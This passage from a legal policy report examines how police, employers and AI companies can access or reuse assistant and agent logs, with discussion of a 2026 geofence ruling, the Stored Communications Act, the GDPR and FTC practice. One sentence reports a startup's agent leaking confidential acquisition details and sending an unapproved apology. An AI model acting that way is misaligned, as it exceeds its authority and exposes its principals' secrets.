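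OpenAI is not unusual in this. Microsoft stores employees' conversations with its Copilot assistant in their work mailboxes, where authorized compliance staff can search them. Employers have good reasons to want this access. A bank may have to show a regulator how an employee reached a decision, and a company whose designs have leaked needs to know whether an employee pasted them into a prompt. Employers may also need an agent's log to trace a mistake.

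An employer can also use the same log to monitor staff. Suppose Helen asks the assistant at work how much sick leave she has left, has it draft an email to her manager about a heart condition, and then deletes the draft. The log may still contain the draft, which her manager would not have seen in an ordinary email system unless she had sent it. An agent's log could also show how often she corrected its work, how long she took to approve each step and which tasks she did herself. An employer might collect all this for security and consult it a year later when choosing whom to lay off.

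In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the consulting company Accenture had begun to count some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and would consider regular use in promotion decisions. Accenture had a legitimate aim, which was to get staff to adopt the tools, and it told them about the policy. But it turned log-in records, which normally exist to run and secure a system, into a measure of performance. The measure is also unreliable, because employees can raise their count by logging in without using the tools.

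## When police need a warrant for data held by a company

An employer can read an AI assistant's logs because the employer controls the account, but American police usually have to get them from the company that stores them. Whether police need a warrant depends largely on the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars "unreasonable searches and seizures". They generally need one if getting a record counts as a search, but otherwise a prosecutor's subpoena may be enough.

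For most of the past fifty years, it did not count as a search when police got a customer's records from a company. The U.S. Supreme Court sharply narrowed that rule in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. The case concerned phone locations and the opinion does not mention AI, but it is now the natural starting point for deciding whether police need a warrant for an agent's log.

### The older cases

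Until the 1960s, judges mostly decided whether police had carried out a search by asking whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had carried out a search when they recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. Since then, a search has included any official intrusion on something a person tries to keep private, if society regards the person's expectation of privacy as reasonable.

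The Court made a large exception in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that a broad version of the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, because people share it simply by using a product.

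In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused for the first time to extend the doctrine. Police had obtained, without a warrant, cell-tower records showing roughly where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they revealed far more than checks or dialed numbers, and that the suspect had not really chosen to share them, because modern life is hard to manage without a phone. But the Court called its ruling narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

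### The Virginia bank robbery

On May 20, 2019, an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Video showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They served Google with a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a virtual boundary at a certain time. Google's Location History feature logged a phone's position about every two minutes for users who had turned it on.

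Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine of the phones, and Google supplied two hours of those phones' movements, inside and outside the boundary. The officers then picked three of the nine and got the users' names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

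Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude this evidence. The judge found the warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, the judges split seven to seven on whether a search had taken place.

The Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that it had. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Location History was even more revealing than the cell tower records in *Carpenter*. Location History placed a phone within about 20 meters, while a cell tower could only place it within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. It recorded around 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building the phone was on. Users also treated the record as their own, for example by using it to look up a restaurant they had liked.

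The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count, and that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went. But a stop at Northgate Clinic would show why, because it treats only heart patients. Kagan's main answer was that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period. If police can pick any two hours from a complete record, they have great power over everyone in it, even if they take only a little each time.

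The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted users repeatedly, often with a warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires some choice of this kind, she wrote, and people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He regarded the location record as Chatrie's property, which Google was only looking after, as a valet looks after a customer's car.

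### The dissent and the question sent back

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Court should not have taken the case, because the good-faith rule would probably keep Chatrie's conviction in place however the Court ruled. He also argued that the third-party doctrine should have decided the case. The data covered two hours, the boundary centered on a public place, and most Google users managed without Location History. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in this data.

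Alito's best argument is that the majority did not make clear which records require a warrant. Police would need one to learn from Helen's phone that she had spent an hour at Northgate Clinic, but because the Court did not overrule *Miller*, the Fourth Amendment would not require one for the bank record of her payment to the clinic. Alito asked what the rule now is for Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Kagan's opinion gives lower courts little help with this.

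The Court also left the warrant's validity to the appeals court, which must decide whether the police had good enough grounds for each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each one precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have struck down the last two steps because officers, rather than a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. They had first asked for fuller data on all 19 phones and cut the list only when Google insisted. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the good-faith rule will probably defeat Chatrie, and nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant.

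### A chat or screenshot log

The reasoning in *Chatrie* favors requiring a warrant for Helen's booking log. Kagan listed emails, documents, photographs and calendars among the things that users regard as their own even when Google stores them, and the log contains pieces of Helen's email and calendar. It would be odd if police needed a warrant for the calendar but not for her agent's screenshot of it. Helen may never open the log, which makes it less like a diary than Location History was, but the Court also protected cell-tower records, which few phone users look at.

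The remark about emails and calendars in *Chatrie* was not part of the holding, according to Paul, Weiss's briefing *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. *United States v. Warshak* (2010) gives firmer support for requiring a warrant. In that case, a federal appeals court held that the government needs one for the content of emails that a commercial provider stores. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defense lawyers to rely on both cases rather than *Chatrie* alone, which is about location.

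As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service. One reason may be that police have tended to get warrants anyway. In June 2026 a judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. The man had said the records would expose his defense strategy. Because the government already had a warrant, the judge did not have to decide whether it needed one.

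In February, Judge Rakoff ruled that Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude were not confidential, which points the other way. But he was deciding whether attorney-client privilege applied, which is a different test, and he ruled four months before *Chatrie*. The case also concerned the consumer version of Claude, as O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes, so conversations on a business account with stricter terms might be better protected.

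A user's claim to privacy may be weaker with an agent than with a simple chatbot. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, warns that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where several agents or plug-ins from different companies can see the data. Helen's agent dealt with her email provider, her insurer and several clinics. She could argue that she never wanted any of them to read the whole log, just as Google's users did not want Google to study their movements. That argument seems sound to the extent that each company saw only its own part of the log.

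Paul has less protection than Helen, even though he appears in her log. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and Alito noted that Chatrie could not rely on the privacy of people in a church that was also inside the geofence. If police illegally obtained Helen's log and found Paul's email about killing his landlord, Paul probably could not have the email excluded from his own trial.

### A bystander in a robotaxi's video

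The precedents mostly suggest that police do not need a warrant for a robotaxi's video of a pedestrian. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, because anyone can see them. Helen also cannot claim that the video is hers. She may not have a Waymo account or know that the car filmed her. If police asked for one clip of a street corner, a subpoena would probably satisfy the Constitution. Waymo's practice of asking for a warrant or court order therefore gives bystanders more protection than they can count on from the courts.

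Federal courts have generally rejected challenges to license plate readers and to searches of their databases, but some judges have warned that the outcome could change as the technology improves. One appeals court allowed police to use a pole camera but said that longer surveillance, or combining the camera with facial recognition or AI, might raise further concerns. Another, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, ruled against a program that filmed a large part of Baltimore from the air for 12 hours a day.

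A request to a robotaxi company could resemble either of those cases. Ten minutes of video from outside a burgled shop is much like the shop's own security tape. Searching a week of video from every car for a woman in a blue coat would produce a record of Helen's movements, the kind of record that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) reads *Chatrie* as confirming that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in public. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose lawyers litigated the case, argues in NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States* that police should now need a warrant for plate-reader data.

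These readings may prove right, but they leave out part of Kagan's opinion. She distinguished *Knotts* partly because a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. A robotaxi's cameras don't follow anyone into Northgate Clinic, so whether the week-long search requires a warrant is still an open question.

Passengers have a stronger claim than pedestrians that police need a warrant for their data. Waymo's record of Helen's trip to the clinic is location data linked to her account, and Justice Kagan mentioned ride-sharing apps among the services that track people's phones.

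### A robot's map of a house

Courts protect the inside of a home more strongly than any public place. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they pointed a heat-sensing camera at it from outside, even though the camera showed no intimate details. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), it had reached the same result for a radio beeper that could reveal whether an object was inside a home. Officers would need a warrant to map Helen's rooms through the walls with their own device.

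The law is less certain when Helen's robot makes the map and the robot's maker stores it. Prosecutors could say that she bought the robot and accepted its terms, much as Miller chose to use a bank. The Court protected phone records partly because people need phones to take part in modern life, and hardly anyone needs a home robot for that. Kagan refused to make privacy depend on how popular a feature is, but she was writing about smartphones, so a court would have to extend her reasoning to robots. It would probably be willing to, given the home cases, especially if Helen can view and edit the map in an app on her phone.

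A floor plan alone would rarely interest a detective, but a series of timestamped maps could show that a bedroom door, open on all other nights, was shut on the night of a murder. This is similar to the information in *Karo*, where the Court objected to police learning what was in a house at a particular time.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when it was unclear whether the Fourth Amendment protected messages held by a computer company. The Act sets out what police need to demand such data and limits what companies may disclose voluntarily. The requirements depend on the type of data.

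| Data in Helen's account | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, session times | Subpoena |
| Other non-content records, such as which outside accounts she connected | Court order based on specific facts |
| Content stored for 180 days or less | Warrant |
| Content stored for longer | Subpoena or court order, with notice to the user |

Under the Act's wording, police would need a warrant to get the content of Helen's March 1 booking until August 28, and only a subpoena after that. McCutcheon (2024) argues that this 180-day rule is unconstitutional, and the judges in *Warshak* held that the government cannot use the Act to get email content without a warrant. Pfefferkorn notes that large technology companies now generally insist on a warrant for all content.

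The Act applies to providers that let users send or receive electronic communications and to those that offer computer storage or processing to the public. Lawfare describes these definitions as an attempt to future-proof the law. Whether they cover AI services is in dispute, as the Tumbler Ridge cases showed.

The case that the Act covers chatbots is fairly strong. Pfefferkorn points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, and have counted search terms as content. Two other surveillance specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, use the Act's legislative history to reach the same conclusion about prompts. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel agreed that the Act covers many chatbots but conceded that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

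A company could also fall outside the Act because of how it uses the data. The protection for content in computer storage applies only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and may not use it for anything else. In 2024 a California appeals court reasoned that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used people's messages for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision. OpenAI uses chats to train models and choose ads, so the same argument could apply to it, which would make it easier for police to get those chats.

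*From Prompt to Production*, in Colorado Lawyer, explains that if the Act does not apply, users also lose its general ban on companies voluntarily disclosing content. A company could then hand over chats unless its own promises or another law prevented this. Coverage has a drawback too, because the same definitions help decide which companies the government can compel to assist with foreign-intelligence surveillance (Pervaiz, 2026).

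The Act also has no rule that keeps evidence obtained in breach of it out of a criminal trial, so Helen would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment to exclude her log. The Act probably does not cover a robotaxi's street video, because the video is not a message or a file that a customer stored.

### Everyone who typed a given prompt

Suppose somebody burns down Northgate Clinic and the police have no suspect. They ask OpenAI for every account in which "Northgate Clinic" appeared during the previous two weeks. This is a reverse search, like the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*, but based on words instead of a place.

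A valid warrant requires probable cause, which the Court describes as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. It must also describe the search with *particularity*, precisely enough that officers cannot rummage through whatever they like. Suppose 400 accounts match and one belongs to the arsonist. The other 399 belong to patients, nurses and perhaps a taxi driver looking for parking. Helen would be among them even if she had never typed the clinic's name, because her agent opened its website while comparing appointments.

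The two sides disagree about what police must have probable cause to believe. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that police needed only good reason to think that Google held information that would help solve the crime. By that standard, the demand to OpenAI is probably valid. Critics say that police need a reason to suspect each person whose data they take, and here the chance that any one account belongs to the arsonist is 0.25%. The critics' standard would rule out almost every reverse search, including some that solve serious crimes.

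Courts are divided on geofence warrants. In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that they are unconstitutional general warrants. Cushing (2026) reports in *3rd party doctrine* that a federal judge in Mississippi has since upheld a decision to reject warrants for every phone connected to certain cell towers. The law professor Kerr (2026) argued to the Supreme Court in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that tight limits on time and area can make a geofence warrant particular enough, though he was unsure about the second step in Chatrie's case.

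The highest courts of two states have reached opposite results on search terms. Colorado's court found in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their Google search history under the state's constitution. It added that a warrant for such searches needs special care because searching involves free expression. Pennsylvania's court found in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, as Fallon reports. *Chatrie* weakens the Pennsylvania ruling but does not overturn it. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the free-expression argument is stronger for prompts than for searches, because people often write out a whole paragraph of reasoning to a chatbot.

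A demand can be very narrow, as in the Maine case, or extremely broad, depending on the wording of the prompt. A judge could limit the harm by having the company first report only the number of matching accounts, then requiring the police to justify each name they want. This would meet Jackson's objection to the later steps in *Chatrie*. Copying Google's first step, releasing data without names, would work less well because chats often identify the people who wrote them, while location points without names are fairly anonymous.

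A court may find a reverse warrant invalid and still admit the evidence under the good-faith rule, so police can face little consequence for an overbroad request. Limits that companies build into their own systems are therefore important. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they grew to over a quarter of its US warrants. It later moved location data onto users' phones, and Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI could similarly redesign its systems so that it could not answer reverse demands.

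### Where police do not need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that reports a user on its own initiative, as Waymo did when it called the police in San Mateo, does not carry out a search in the constitutional sense. The Amendment does apply if the company acts as the government's agent. A law that forced AI companies to scan every chat for threats might turn the scanning into a government search, which is another reason for any reporting duty to cover only threats that staff have already found.

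Police can also act without a warrant in an emergency. Kagan wrote that *Chatrie* does not cast doubt on geofence searches in such cases. If a child were missing, officers could immediately ask for an afternoon's robotaxi video. The Stored Communications Act has a similar exception for danger of death or serious injury.

Consent is often the easiest way for police to get data. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police said that the suspect had given them a phone's passcode and agreed to a search. They found a ChatGPT conversation on the phone in which the user asked what would happen to somebody who smashed car windshields. An owner's consent can also expose other people, as with Ring doorbells. If Helen gave detectives her robot's video, for example, it could expose Paul.

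The government can sometimes buy data that it would otherwise need legal process to obtain. A company covered by the Stored Communications Act cannot simply sell customer records to the police, but the Act allows it to give non-content records to private buyers. A data broker that the Act doesn't cover can then resell them to the government. Such data can enter the market the way General Motors' location records did. The records, collected every three seconds, went to companies that licensed them to others.

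Asked whether the government can still buy personal data after *Chatrie*, Solove answers "Maybe." Kagan's opinion supports both sides, because in one passage police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data, which would not cover purchases, and in another they do so when they "acquire" it, which would. The second reading fits the purpose of the ruling better, because an officer who buys data on a person's movements learns what an officer with a warrant would, without having to persuade a judge.

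### Police access in the European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine, and people keep their right to data protection when they give information to a company. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on police access to phone traffic and location records that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. Police may get these records only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security, and normally only after a court or independent body has approved the request. A prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough.

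American judges can issue a warrant for almost any crime, however minor. The European test depends on the seriousness of the offense as well as the strength of the evidence, so it more directly addresses the shift from using data to find missing children to using it to fine people for littering.

Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let authorities in most member states send orders directly to a provider in another member state. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber details, but a judge has to approve one for content, which is generally available only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves conversations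 might qualify, but a company could dispute this, much as lawyers in the United States dispute the definitions from 1986.

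## Legal limits on a company's own reuse of data

Data protection and consumer law limit how a company can reuse data it already holds. The company behind Helen's booking agent would not need a warrant to choose her ads from the log or sell the log to an insurer, because the Fourth Amendment would not apply. European law requires the company to compare the new use with the purpose for which it collected the data. Under American federal law, the question is mostly whether the company broke a promise or treated people unfairly.

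### The European compatibility test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Its principle of purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires a company to decide why it wants personal data before collecting it, and to state the purpose specifically enough to check. In a 2013 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulators listed "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" as descriptions that are usually too vague.

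The company must also avoid later uses that are incompatible with the stated purpose. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new use is compatible: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).

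The factors have no weights or passing score, and the company runs the test itself. A regulator might not see the result unless somebody complains. But the company must tell people about the new purpose before reusing their data, which gives them a chance to object.

### Three new uses for Helen's log

Suppose Helen lives in the EU and the company collected her log only to book the heart appointment. The table applies the five factors to three new uses.

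| Factor | Fixing a fault | Choosing ads | Sending the log to a life insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the booking | Close, if the agent made a mistake while booking | Weak, since ads fund the service but don't help with the booking | None |
| Context | Users expect a company to repair its product | Helen gave an assistant a private errand | Helen never dealt with this insurer |
| Nature of the data | Health details, and facts about Paul and her son | The same | The same |
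| Consequences | An engineer may read about her heart | Ads may hint at her illness to anyone who sees her screen | A higher price or no policy |
| Safeguards | Codes for names, few readers, early deletion | The company could leave out medical pages | Few, because the insurer needs her name |

The company can probably use the log to find out why the agent booked the wrong clinic. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar use of data in *Digi* (2022). After a server fault, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customers' details into a test database and forgot to delete it. About a year and a half later, an ethical hacker got into the database and told the company. The Court held that copying data to run tests and correct errors can be compatible with the original purpose, but that keeping the copy longer than the tests require breaches the GDPR's separate limit on storage. The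 Hungarian regulator had fined Digi 100 million forints (about €250,000).

On this reasoning, engineers could study the record of Helen's failed booking until they finished the repair, but could not keep it any longer in case another fault turned up. Companies that want to keep old logs to find rare accidents would do better to declare that purpose at the start, with its own retention period, than to rely on the compatibility test afterwards.

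Using the log to choose ads would probably fail the test. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court found that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to personalize ads with their data unless they consent. People have even less reason to expect this of an agent that reads a referral letter. In a 2024 case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the Court added that a network may not target ads with all the data it holds, without limits on the data's age and type. That would count against using years-old conversations.

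Sending the log to a life insurer is the clearest failure. The agent could send a referral number to Helen's health insurer to confirm her cover, because that is part of the task she set, but it could not send the same number to a life insurer.

Passing the test would not be enough for the medical parts of the log. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, and the likely exception here is Helen's explicit consent. The Court reads "health data" broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it included the details that customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines need no prescription. A memory such as "Helen uses Northgate Clinic" would very likely count too, although it contains no diagnosis. The engineer would therefore need either Helen's explicit consent or a copy of the log without the medical details. Removing those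 details is hard when the fault concerns which clinic the agent chose.

### Consent, statutes and the police

The compatibility test does not apply if the person consents to the new use or if a specific law provides for it. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and Helen must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. If she consented, the company could use her log to choose ads, even ads unrelated to the booking. But she could not consent for Paul, so the company would need another justification for using the information about him in the log.

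A law can allow data to be used beyond its original purpose if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, which include public security and the investigation of crime. So when a judge orders a company to produce Helen's log under a national code of criminal procedure, the company does not weigh the five factors of the test. Helen's protection has to come from the law that authorizes the order, including the limits that the Court set for phone records in *Prokuratuur*. Once the police have the log, a separate EU directive governs how they use it.

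The GDPR's preamble accepts that a company may voluntarily report a possible crime and send the relevant data to the authorities "in individual cases". But in the 2023 Meta case, the EU Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot in principle treat gathering and sharing data for law enforcement as a legitimate interest of its own. A robotaxi company in Europe could therefore report a shooting that its cameras had filmed, but it would need a basis in statute to store street video for the police to search every day for litterers.

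### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. The bill is also called the Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, rejected the Commission's most far-reaching idea and kept the current definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission wanted to change the definition so that information would not necessarily be personal just because it could be used to identify someone. A company that bought Helen's log with the names removed might then have argued that the GDPR, including purpose limitation, did not apply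 to it.

The Council wants to make AI training easier. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, companies could train on personal data on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking first or pseudonymizing the data, as long as people have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. A legitimate interest gives a company a lawful ground for training, but it doesn't by itself show that training is compatible with the purpose for which the company collected a particular conversation.

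An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would create an exception for health and other sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident, but the exception would not cover sensitive data "collected through prompts". Helen's request for a heart specialist would therefore stay protected. It is less clear whether the referral letter and the clinic's web page would, because the agent fetched them itself. If the final law keeps the word "prompts", companies and regulators will probably argue over whether it includes what an agent reads while working.

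The May draft would also treat further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, without the five-factor test, provided the researchers follow the GDPR's safeguards. Such research could serve commercial interests, so an AI company might try to bring model development under this rule. The draft partly guards against this by requiring a case-by-case assessment that doesn't rely only on the company's own description of its work.

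Some critics worry more about whether people can discover reuse at all than about the test. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend their rights at work. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, summarized in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

None of this is law yet. Parliament has to agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl expected that in February 2027. But on December 7, 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that a split in the EPP, the largest group in Parliament, had paused the talks in Parliament. Svenskt Näringsliv is a Swedish business lobby that wants the simplifications to go further.

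### Whether an open-ended agent has a purpose

Helen's log was easy to test because she had asked for one thing. A general assistant might book a clinic, compare mortgages and draft a complaint to a landlord in the same week, and its maker has to state a purpose for collecting data before any of this happens. A purpose such as "helping the user with tasks" is about as vague as "improving users' experience".

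Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the data they use for training, validation and testing, and to take account of the "original purpose" for which any personal data was collected. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, argues that this assumes a company collects data at identifiable moments and for defined purposes. Agents take in much of their data while they work, after release, and there may be no single original purpose to compare with a later use. Techniques such as pseudonymization also work best on a finished data set, but an agent may use new data before anyone can remove the names.

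The same difficulty affects the privacy risk assessments that companies must carry out before they deploy certain systems. These assessments work best when a company can list in advance what data it will process and why. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an assistant that arranges a medical appointment. It may need to give the clinic the user's name and medical history, but it should not share financial information that it can also see. In 2025, a startup's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

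In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 peer-reviewed works, Raji and Bashir (2026) argue that agents store and reuse data on a scale that strains purpose limitation, and that privacy laws mostly regulate collection and neglect repurposing. The second point is a fair criticism of laws that rely on a notice at sign-up, but it is less fair to the GDPR, since Article 6(4) is entirely about repurposing.

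In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that an agent's purpose cannot drift by itself, because the developer's standing instructions and the tools it connects set firm bounds on what the agent can do. They are replying to the UK's data protection regulator, which had warned of an agent's purposes "being too wide". They argue that if an agent reads more personal data than it needs, the developer failed to restrict its access, so the law should regulate the developer's decisions about permissions and data access.

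This correction is useful because a regulator can inspect those decisions. It could ask why a booking agent can open a whole inbox when it needs one email, and the GDPR already requires companies to build data protection into their designs. Osmond and Jego's reply is consistent with their view that an agent's individual steps are unforeseeable, since a developer can limit what data an agent can access without knowing which of the permitted data it will use.

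Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not what the company later does with the log. Even if an agent could access only one letter and one clinic's website, it would still leave a record that Helen has a heart problem, and the company could sell that record. Users may also widen the access themselves, as Helen did when she connected her email to avoid looking up a letter.

The dispute becomes more manageable if the law defines the purpose by the task, as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* does. Helen's assistant may have no single purpose, but her request on March 1 did, and the company can compare advertising, training or a sale with that purpose as easily as an ordinary booking site could. The comparison is harder for agent memory. The agent might learn from a medical booking that Paul drives Helen to appointments, then use that months later to plan a party. The company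 would say both tasks help Helen, and most users would probably agree unless the agent mentioned the appointments to a guest. The lack of a single original purpose therefore makes it hard to judge what agents do across tasks, but it is a weak justification for a company to use the data for its own purposes.

Article 10 could help in a narrower way. If a company trained a hiring system on old agent logs, the system would be high-risk, so its provider would have to record where the data came from, including that Helen's log came from a medical booking. A regulator could then find the mismatch in those records. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that when a provider builds on another company's model, it is unclear whether "training data" includes everything that went into that model, and information about why the data was originally collected may be hard to get in practice. Article 10's duties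 also won't apply before December 2027.

### Broken promises and changed terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. The FTC relies mainly on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

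Twitter's use of security data for advertising is a clear example of function creep under the deception rule. Between 2013 and 2019, more than 140 million users gave Twitter phone numbers or email addresses after it asked for them to secure their accounts. Twitter then let advertisers use them to target ads. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty, which the government could seek because a 2011 FTC order already barred Twitter from misleading people about privacy.

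Deception cases depend on what the company told people. The FTC has fewer grounds for one if a company says little or reserves every possible use in a long policy. This tempts companies to write a broad policy, or to start with a narrow one and broaden it after collecting the data.

For more than 20 years, the FTC has opposed companies applying new privacy terms to data they have already collected. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then changed its policy and rented out the details of people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC called this change unfair, and the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar claim against the genetic testing company 1Health.io, which had widened the list of companies that could receive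 existing customers' data and had not notified those customers. 1Health.io paid $75,000, partly over lax security. FTC staff warned in a February 2024 post that quietly rewriting terms to allow AI training on existing data could be unfair or deceptive.

Under this approach, a company that gives proper notice may change its terms for data it collects later, but it needs people's express consent to make any important change for data it already holds. By that standard, OpenAI faces more legal risk than Meta, because Meta set a cut-off date for AI conversations and OpenAI did not. A case against OpenAI would depend on its earlier terms, which appear to have ruled out targeted advertising.

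The approach also has a large gap because it protects the user who received the promise, and a bystander usually received none. Helen's AI company has no terms with Paul that it could break.

### California's expectations rule

California comes closer to the European model. The California Consumer Privacy Act allows a business to use personal data only as far as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it collected the data for, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The state's regulations start from what consumers reasonably expect, which depends on five factors: the relationship between the person and the business, the type of data, its source, how clear the company's disclosures were, and how obvious it was that other companies were involved. A business needs consent to go beyond those expectations.

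The result for Helen's log would probably be much the same in California as in Europe. She would expect the company to use the log to fix a fault, but not to send it to a life insurer. But the disclosure factor gives companies more freedom in California, because a prominent notice can change what people expect. A sentence deep in a privacy policy should not have the same effect.

In July 2025 California's attorney general applied the rule to Healthline, a health information website, which agreed to pay $1.55 million. Healthline had given advertising companies the titles of articles that people read, including titles suggesting that the reader had already been diagnosed with a particular condition. The attorney general argued that readers would not expect this, whatever the privacy policy allowed. An agent that compares heart clinics produces similar evidence about its user, so the case is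 a useful precedent for ads based on agent logs. The state's later case against General Motors used the same part of the law.

The law restricts police access to data less than it restricts a company's own reuse. Businesses may comply with subpoenas and court orders, and may cooperate with the police over conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The law applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or handle a lot of personal data, so it may not cover a small company that makes home robots.

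### When the company is sold or fails

Privacy policies commonly allow a company to transfer personal data to whoever buys the company. In the FTC's view, the buyer must keep the seller's privacy promises. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's promises still applied. Two years later WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers with Facebook. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the merger review about whether it could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts, but left the data sharing itself to other regulators.

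A bankrupt company has a stronger incentive to break its privacy promises, because customer data may be the most valuable thing it has left to sell. After the toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in 2000 despite having promised never to share it, Congress changed the bankruptcy law. A court can now approve a sale that breaks the company's privacy policy only if an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise on it and the court finds that no one has shown the sale would violate other law.

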